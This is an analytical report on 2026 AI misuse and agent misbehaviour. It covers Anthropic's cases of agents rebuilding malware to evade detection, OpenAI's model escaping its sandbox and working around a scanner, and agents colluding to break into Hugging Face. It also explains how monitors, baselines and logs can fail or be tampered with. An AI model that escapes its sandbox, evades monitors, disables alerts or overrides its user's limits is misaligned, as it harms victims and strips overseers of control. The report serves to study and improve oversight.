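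Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it has identified. They show what some attackers have managed to do with Claude, but not how often it happens. This limits what readers can conclude from several of the report's more general statements, such as the claim that AI directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the operations described. If Anthropic had caught 980 attackers who asked for help with phishing emails and 20 who ran teams of agents, a report on the 20 most novel cases would consist entirely of agent attacks, although they made up 2 per cent of the total.

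The same selection makes it hard to establish a trend. Anthropic concludes that AI's role in cyber operations has become increasingly autonomous, which is plausible because the models have improved a great deal. But a company that selects cases for novelty will tend to publish more autonomous ones each time, even if most attackers haven't changed their habits. Anthropic also cautions that more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

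### GTG-20006 and the rebuilt malware

GTG-20006 is an espionage operation against Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats, defence companies and people connected with US foreign policy. One of its operators is a Russian speaker who uses the name JackPoterz. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian intelligence.

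The operators used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most unusually, they had agents monitor whether security products had started to recognise their malware. If one had, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested the malware until nothing flagged it. The operators mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.

Defenders usually gain some time when they publish a new detection, because the attacker has to replace a tool. Anthropic argues that this kind of automation could, "at least in theory", remove that delay. It gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often the new version went undetected on a victim's computer. If the argument is right, companies will need behavioural monitoring as well as lists of known malicious files, since rebuilt malware may still have to steal the same passwords.

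The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. They took mail from at least eight organisations in a separate campaign against cloud accounts. They stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a technology authority in North Africa. They also broke into at least three firms that run Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to their own servers to offer the guests malware.

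Anthropic counted more than 20 distinct organisations across the operation's planning, reconnaissance and live attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says the campaign "hit" more than 20, a stronger claim than Anthropic's, because the count could include organisations whose mail servers the attackers had only scanned or planned to scan.

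### GTG-50014 and the stolen AI keys

The second case concerns criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They worked in separate clusters with their own tools. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. He ran a similar search of programmers' accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The two searches provided the access used in most of the confirmed breaches linked to him.

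The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic doesn't say they copied them all. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the same affiliate extracted more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens covering over 40 companies, and agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

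Anthropic wants to know how much "uplift" AI gave the attackers, meaning how much more harm they did than they could have done without it. The speeds above don't measure this, because there is no similar attack without AI to compare them with. An ordinary script can also copy 2,100 tokens quickly once somebody has found them. Anthropic also observed that operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the AI to work out where the valuable data was. This is better evidence of uplift, because a script written in advance would struggle to do the same.

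During several break-ins, the affiliates also stole the victims' keys for AI services. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner was billed for this use and appeared responsible for the attacks, which Anthropic's records listed under the owner's account. To stop such an attacker, the vendor has to distinguish the thief's requests from the owner's or cut off the victim's access as well.

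Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their most important systems, and to buy AI access only through authorised channels. The advice about keys is sound and follows from the cases. Short-lived credentials, which Microsoft and OpenAI recommend, would also help. The advice about authorised channels suits Anthropic commercially, but the report contains a good reason for it. One group sold cheap access to "Claude" but supplied another model, and stole customers' credentials through software the customers installed.

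Anthropic doesn't consistently say where each fact in the two cyber cases came from. The following table gives the most likely source for some of these facts, judging by Anthropic's wording.

| Finding | Probable source | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rebuilt GTG-20006's malware | Claude's logs | How often the new versions worked on victims' computers |
| GTG-20006 is linked to Midnight Blizzard | The attackers' behaviour, compared with public reporting | The identity of the people involved |
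| Attackers redirected hotel guests' traffic | Claude's logs, plus a Microsoft report of July 2026 on the same method | How many guests installed the malware |
| GTG-50014 extracted 2,100 sets of tokens | Claude's logs | How many of the tokens the attackers used |
| GTG-50014 could control customers' car chargers at an energy company | The attackers' claim | Whether it was true |
| GTG-50014 collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies it had robbed | An attacker's claim | Whether the companies paid |

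Anthropic says it contacted victims of GTG-50014, who may have confirmed some of the losses. The Microsoft report is the most useful outside evidence, because Microsoft doesn't depend on Claude's logs. The report supports Anthropic's account of how the hotel attack worked, but not necessarily of what the agents did.

### The reseller with no stored text

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. The application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges.

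Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a reseller's platform, which served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, meaning that the vendor keeps no text from the requests. Anthropic seems to have learned about the platform because this request took another route, and because the platform's developers built their software using ordinary accounts, whose text Anthropic could read. It could therefore study how the developers worked, but it couldn't read what most of the scientists had asked.

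Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay. The operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that retained no data. The developers had also set up another company's model to answer requests that Claude refused.

Nobody has established that the scientists meant any harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Klein told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic argues that vendors should offer advanced biological capabilities only to verified users and keep enough data to identify misuse. The case partly supports this, since Anthropic could have examined months of requests after the first alert if it had stored their text. But stored text would also expose the unpublished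 work of honest scientists, and it wouldn't have helped with requests that went to the other company's model.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search included harmless projects, it is better evidence of how common misuse is than any of the five biology cases in the report. It presumably leaves out scientists whose requests Anthropic did not retain.

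### Cases that cross several vendors

Anthropic attributes a network of more than 20 fake dating apps to a Chinese company that used models from several vendors. Claude wrote the messages for over 4,700 fake profiles, and at least 25,000 real people exchanged messages with these profiles in two weeks. Another vendor's model suggested replies for the paid workers who also appeared on the apps, and a third vendor's model edited the profile pictures. If each vendor reported the network, adding up the cases in their reports would count it three times.

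OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of misuse. Anthropic credits OpenAI with drawing attention to illicit distillation since early 2025, and notes that Google published a tracker of such attacks earlier in 2026. As Anthropic describes it, Google's tracker is organised around one kind of attack, whereas Anthropic mostly presents one attacker at a time and gives each a number. Readers can follow a technique's development more closely in a tracker, but case reports make it easier to see how an attacker combines several techniques.

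### JADEPUFFER

An attack may also leave no trace in the records of any vendor that publishes such reports. On 1 July 2026, Sysdig, a security vendor that protects cloud systems, published its analysis of an extortion attack that it calls JADEPUFFER. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026), Sysdig considers it the first publicly documented ransomware operation in which an autonomous agent did the main work of the intrusion. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key.)

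Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes how the attack began with a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The agent then explored the system, collected credentials and looked for sensitive data. Finally, it encrypted data and delivered a ransom note, though CyberScoop reports that the agent didn't carry out every step of the attack.

Other security firms were less impressed. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, cites her colleague Aaron Walton's view that an unskilled human operator still directed the model. The attack supplied no bitcoin address and stored no decryption keys, so victims could not have paid the ransom and the attacker could not have unlocked their files. A company hit by an attack like this one could recover its files only from good backups. ZeroFox similarly considers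 the output of such agents unreliable, and had not yet seen anyone sell a ready-made kit for these attacks.

In cases like this, a security vendor such as Sysdig can record how an agent retries a failed step on the victim's machines, while a model vendor such as Anthropic may have the instructions that would show how much a person directed the attack. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, those instructions may not be in any vendor's records.

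Anthropic doesn't mention JADEPUFFER in its September report, which came out ten weeks after Sysdig's analysis. This doesn't establish that the attacker used a different model. Anthropic may have seen the activity and left it out, missed it, or never received the requests.

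## OpenAI's monitoring of a long-running model

The criminals and spies in Anthropic's reports gave Claude harmful orders, but an agent can also cause harm on a legitimate task if it uses methods its user has forbidden. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives examples of this and explains how OpenAI responded. The examples all involve agents that OpenAI was using or testing internally, not agents used by customers.

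### The incidents and the pause

All the agents ran on one unreleased model, which OpenAI had designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for another way to proceed, whereas earlier models usually stopped and reported back.

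In one internal evaluation, the agent worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask for a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on the public site GitHub. The agent followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its result publicly.

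OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The mechanism resembles a prompt injection because text that the agent read during the task overrode its user's instructions, although nobody had planted the text to mislead the agent.

In another case, the agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt, and the agent worked around the scanner. It said it was doing so in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. The transcript therefore contained the evidence, but a control that checked one action at a time did not use it.

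OpenAI had unusually complete records of these sessions because it was the model vendor, the platform and the customer. It could read the agent's reasoning and commands and see what happened on the machines. It doesn't say how its staff first noticed the incidents. After it paused internal access, it turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm is false.

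To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the agent had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that it judged all the missed ones low-severity. It does not report the number of replays, catches or false alarms. The agent didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because a model's output varies and OpenAI could not recreate the environments perfectly.

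The low-severity label is debatable. In one missed case, the agent logged in to other machines under its user's name and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines, all for no good reason. An intruder looking for data might begin similarly. In another missed case, the agent issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out and did nothing, but the case would rate as more severe if judged by what the command could have done.

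OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. How reassuring this is depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI doesn't give. Suppose the agent had seriously overstepped in one session in 500 before the pause, and staff had run 500 sessions since. Even if the new safeguards had no effect at all, the chance of a clean record would be:

(499/500)^500 ≈ 37 per cent

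### From a fixed rule to an alert

Behavioural monitoring checks an agent's actions against a rule or against its usual pattern. The simplest version uses a fixed rule. The shop in the parcel example might forbid its support agent from emailing more than 50 people in one session. Such a rule takes few resources to run and is easy to explain, but it catches only what its author thought of.

To catch other departures, the shop needs a baseline, a description of what this agent normally does. Suppose the agent looks up two orders per session on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of one. The monitor can score each new session by how many standard deviations it lies from the average. A session with nine look-ups scores:

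(9 − 2) / 1 = 7

The shop also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alert. With a threshold of 4, this session triggers an alert. It may still be harmless, because a customer who asks about nine Christmas presents produces the same score as a thief. A threshold of 8 would avoid that false alarm, but it would also miss a thief who looked up eight orders in a session. That session scores 6, so a threshold of 4 would catch it.

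The monitor can send an alert, pause the session or block a single action. An alert lets the agent carry on while somebody reads the log, so a false alarm causes little disruption, but a harmful action may go ahead before anyone steps in. A pause stops the whole session until a person has looked. A block prevents one action and leaves the session running. Blocking worked reasonably well for models that gave up when they met an obstacle, but it is much weaker against an agent that tries another route. Chetan Arora of Monash University, interviewed in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, argues that a monitor should treat a blocked action followed by a different attempt as a red flag. In a scoring system, each block would then raise the score of the agent's next action.

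### Four permitted actions

A monitor that scores each action separately can miss a theft in which every step is permitted. In this invented session, the shop's agent has permission for everything it does.

| Time | Action | Usual reason for it | Sessions that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Reads a stranger's email | Answering customers | All |
| 09:15 | Exports the list of open enquiries | Weekly report to the manager | 1 in 50 |
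| 09:16 | Creates a public link to a file | Sending return labels | 1 in 20 |
| 09:17 | Replies to the stranger | Answering customers | All |

Neither of the less common actions is rare enough to justify an alert. If they occur independently, both will appear in the same session with a probability of:

1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

That is more suspicious, but a shop with a thousand sessions a day would still see the combination daily by coincidence. The steps are alarming here because they are connected. The agent has sent a stranger a public link to the exported list, whereas in the harmless coincidences the link leads to a return label. The monitor therefore has to follow the data from one step to the next, or at least read the whole session and work out where it is heading. OpenAI's monitor takes the second approach.

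Even this monitoring requires someone to have decided what the agent may do. Arora says that a monitor is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations deploy agents without writing one down. If the shop has never decided whether customer lists may leave the company, an AI reviewer has no rule for judging an agent that sends one out.

### Habits that agents don't have

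Companies that monitor their employees' accounts can use people's regular habits to spot unusual activity. Most people work during the day, from one or two places, and no faster than they can read and type. If a clerk's account copies files at three in the morning, someone should probably check with her, but the same activity is routine for an agent that sorts mail overnight.

Speed is an equally poor guide. Anthropic used an inhuman pace of requests as evidence that GTG-1002 had automated its attacks, but a company that knows it is running agents learns nothing from their speed. Location doesn't help either, because a support agent may run as forty copies in several data centres, whereas a clerk who appears to be in two cities at once has probably had her password stolen. If the shop applies rules designed for people, its agents will constantly set off alarms. The security team will then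 be tempted to exempt them, and an attacker who takes over an agent will be exempt too.

A baseline for each agent avoids most of these false alarms, but a new agent has no history from which to build one. When the vendor updates the model, every agent that uses it may also change its behavior on the same day, which a company's employees never do. Arora also describes agents that gradually gain tools and access until they do far more than anyone approved. A monitor that keeps updating the baseline will treat each small change as normal and never raise an alert. The shop could instead compare the agent with a fixed description from the day somebody last approved its role.

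Baselines work best for agents with narrow jobs, such as support agents, whose sessions resemble one another. An agent working on open research problems may do something new every day, and nearly all of it will be legitimate. This is probably one reason OpenAI's monitor checks for broken constraints instead of unusual activity.

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million sessions, ten are harmful. On average, the monitor will raise:

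10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

That makes about 1,010 alerts, of which about ten are real:

9.9 / 1,010 ≈ 1 per cent

A seller could truthfully advertise this monitor as 99 per cent effective, yet 99 of every 100 alerts the customer received would be false. To make half the alerts real without missing more real cases, the seller would have to cut the false-alarm rate from about 0.1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent.

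The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common harm is. If 1,000 of the million sessions were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 990 real alerts and 999 false ones, so about half would be real. OpenAI saw several serious incidents during limited use of its model, which suggests that harmful sessions were much more common there than among ordinary support agents. A monitor that seems precise inside OpenAI could therefore give a shop mostly false alarms.

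A second check on the flagged sessions can help a great deal. The table shows two hypothetical versions that both keep 95 per cent of the real alerts. One dismisses 99 per cent of the false alerts, and the other dismisses 80 per cent.

| Monitoring | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1 per cent |
| With a second check that dismisses 99 per cent of false alerts | 9.4 | 10 | 48 per cent |
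| With a second check that dismisses 80 per cent of false alerts | 9.4 | 200 | 4 per cent |

If a person needs 15 minutes for each alert, the better second check reduces the work from about 250 hours to about five. But it wrongly dismisses an average of 0.5 real alerts, and it can't recover anything that the first monitor missed.

The weaker version is a realistic worry. If both checks are AI models reading the same transcript, they may well flag the same things. A second check is more useful if it has evidence the first one lacked.

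### OpenAI's layered checks

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, acknowledges that monitoring had not previously covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its main runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

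OpenAI gave more detail on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the system starts with activation probes, small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity while it works. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds anything suspicious, an investigative agent, which can read older parts of the transcript and run code to examine the evidence, reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before a person is alerted.

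OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag. This is a good way to estimate what the probes miss. If the reviewer finds five harmful cases in the sample, the probes have probably missed about a hundred:

5 / 0.05 = 100

The estimate is poor when harm is very rare. If the probes have missed only one case, there is a 95 per cent chance that the sample won't contain it. The estimate also depends on the reviewer recognising harmful cases in the sample. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the same post, explains that OpenAI samples unflagged traffic because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour.

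Internal coding traffic and the main reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its prompt. If a turn lasts for hours, a check at the end can come too late, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the responsible teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and OpenAI expected them to pause the work if they couldn't. Pausing unless the alarm is shown to be false is the right default, but the two periods add up to an hour, which is how long the agent in the NanoGPT evaluation needed to find its way out. By October, urgent alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes,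 and some could pause the work automatically.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored model use. Because of this expense, a small company is unlikely to build anything similar for its support agent.

### Logs that an agent can change

A monitor also depends on its logs being complete and accurate. Suppose the shop's support agent has a separate reporting agent export the customer list, and then emails the result to a stranger. If the two agents' logs don't share a session identifier, they show only one agent writing a report and another answering a customer. Arora lists coordination between agents among the things current monitors are likely to miss, since it may be visible only across the group. The remedy is to pass the original session's identifier to every agent that works on the task. This is easy within one company's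 software but harder when the second agent belongs to someone else.

Some records contain text that an attacker wrote. If the shop's log stores the email with the planted instruction, an AI reviewer will also read the instruction and might be misled by it. Arora also warns of agents that edit their own activity logs, which is possible whenever an agent has permission to write to where the logs are stored.

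An agent can interfere with monitoring without meaning harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because its user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it took this to include the monitoring system's notifications. To anyone relying on those alerts, it would have looked as if there were no problems to report. The shop can guard against this by keeping logs and alert settings out of the agent's reach, and by having the monitor send regular test messages and treating a missing one as an alarm.

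Comparing independent records helps detect both false and missing entries. If the agent's log shows one reply to the stranger and the mail server's log shows two, something is wrong even if each entry looks normal. The comparison works only if different systems wrote the logs, because an error or deletion could affect both in the same way if the agent's software wrote them. OpenAI's comparison of transcripts with network logs follows the same principle.

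The agent's written reasoning made its evasion of the scanner in July easy to understand, but training can make this kind of record particularly unreliable. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents do this. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when its monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. This preserves the reasoning as evidence, but the model also keeps any reward it earned by misbehaving.

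The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions, because they will get better at doing so. OpenAI answered in August that models would soon do most security work, so its safeguards would improve along with the agents. It is not yet known whether the safeguards will improve as fast as the agents, and a few months of alerts aren't enough to tell.

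### Alert times and missing rates

OpenAI's July and August posts contain neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. According to accounts of the October post, when OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the real break-in. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation, and that the monitors were not running in the evaluation where the incident began. OpenAI also expanded the system because of this incident, so the replay is an easier test than a new attack would be.

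A case from September is better evidence because it happened live. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This shows that the system can work in practice, but estimating its detection rate would require knowing how many similar incidents went unnoticed. The model was also still in training, not deployed to customers.

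OpenAI's October post has sections on simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. These tests can produce the missing rates. If staff plant 200 harmful sessions in ordinary traffic and the monitor flags 180, its detection rate on that set is 90 per cent. An audit of randomly chosen alerts can show how many are false. The planted sessions still have to resemble real ones. In December, OpenAI warned that models may notice flaws in a simulated environment and behave differently, and that its own researchers' use of agents may not be typical of other settings.

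For now, these results are a vendor's claims about its own system. Anthropic's figure of 89 per cent for its automated check is more precise, but it comes from a controlled test, so it isn't a production rate either.

OpenAI has also adapted its internal monitoring into a different system for some outside use of its most capable models, subject to technical limits and privacy requirements. NDTV Profit reports that flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. At the shop, the clerk or whoever handles security would then do the second check. They know less about the model than OpenAI's staff, but they can look in the mail server's log.

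## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. No customer had deployed the agents. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. To find out how much its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products.

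A count of attacks by deployed agents should therefore exclude this one. The records of the attack are still relevant to deployed agents, because Hugging Face's systems were in ordinary commercial use and the company had to detect the intruders with the telemetry that any victim would have. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also on sale to the public. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on it. Nearly all the others ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

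The rate at which the agents misbehaved is much weaker evidence about customers' agents. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. OpenAI doesn't give the counts behind this comparison.

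### From the first alert to the published reports

OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it let them install packages from a shared software store. The agents got out of this isolation through flaws in the store. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents in the store |
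| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to probing of its research network |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of the store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
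| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely intruders |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI's telemetry had produced warnings before the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the store, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, then rebuilt it and blocked the paths the agents had used. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of agents communicating with each other.

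Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some could have triggered an earlier response. Better alerts alone might not have helped much, since at least two had already reached the right people.

### What each company could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses an AI model to separate real security signals from routine noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

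The log showed that an intruder had run code on Hugging Face's servers, taken credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but couldn't tell which model drove it, or even whether the model was a jailbroken commercial one or an open-weight one. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a later, fuller forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff had recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server that the agents used as a staging point. They matched these against the company's platform logs. Few victims can expect to get their attacker's logs, so this timeline is probably more complete than most.

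| Question | Hugging Face, when it disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Had someone broken in? | Yes | Yes, in transcripts that nobody had yet checked for it |
| Which model drove the agents? | Unknown | The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents took part? | Unknown; the actions came from a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes | About 700, by METR's count |
| What were they after? | No stated motive | The agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other |
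| What did they reach? | Several internal systems, datasets and credentials | The commands the agents ran and the output they received |

OpenAI's records were richer in almost every respect, but the company did not know there was a victim to look for. Its monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running during this evaluation.

### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face disclosed first because it had alerts about the attack itself, whereas OpenAI's alerts concerned its own network. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

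OpenAI's investigation began two days later with an alert about unusual account activity in its own research systems. By then, other agents had broken further into those systems, though OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and found an account on an outside storage service where agents had been leaving files, including Hugging Face credentials.

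On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software store. One shared credential could have been a coincidence, since these agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where others could have found them too. The storage account and the network name made a coincidence very unlikely.

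These matches worked as indicators of compromise. Hugging Face had extracted such indicators from its log but did not include any in its disclosure. If it had published the network name on 16 July, somebody at OpenAI might have recognised it immediately. But OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the name, which may have been after that date.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to connect the alert to the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the intrusion had already been public for five days without Hugging Face knowing who was responsible.

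| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 7 days, 20 hours |
| From that first command to the match on 20 July | About 9 days |
| From OpenAI's alert of 27 June to the match | 23 days |
| From the last day of the intrusion to Hugging Face's disclosure | 3 days |
| From the match to OpenAI's announcement | 1 day |

OpenAI took nine days to find out what had happened, then disclosed the incident quickly. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened those nine days.

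### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed the terms of an outside review. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known steps of the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that took those steps but is more likely to miss what led up to them. After the reviewers raised this problem, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, all with the agents' written reasoning. The reviewers also received a copy of the message board.

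The reviewers used the board to check how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from it at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. This estimate has some room for error, because if the true share were 95 per cent, a sample of 100 would usually give a figure between about 91 and 99 per cent. Many transcripts had gaps, so the reviewers think they captured a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

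OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers could request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the removals the report mentions.

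The reviewers took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers. It says this affected some judgement calls, but it stands by its substantive claims.

Another weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third, describing an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but is not confident that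 it would have noticed.

The review is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of how well OpenAI dealt with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Only OpenAI's report covers the full period before and after the attack (Fortune, 2026), so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in June and July.

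### Seven hundred agents out of how many?

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

700 / 1,200 ≈ 58 per cent of the agents that used the board

METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were active while it was under way. Over 90 per cent of them joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, and most never used the board. If the total was 20,000 (METR doesn't give an exact number), the attackers were a small minority:

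700 / 20,000 = 3.5 per cent

The low figure is closer to the chance that an agent in this test would end up attacking an outside company, while the high figure reflects how agents behaved once others in their group were already attacking. A company that lets its agents communicate should probably worry more about the high figure, because most of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

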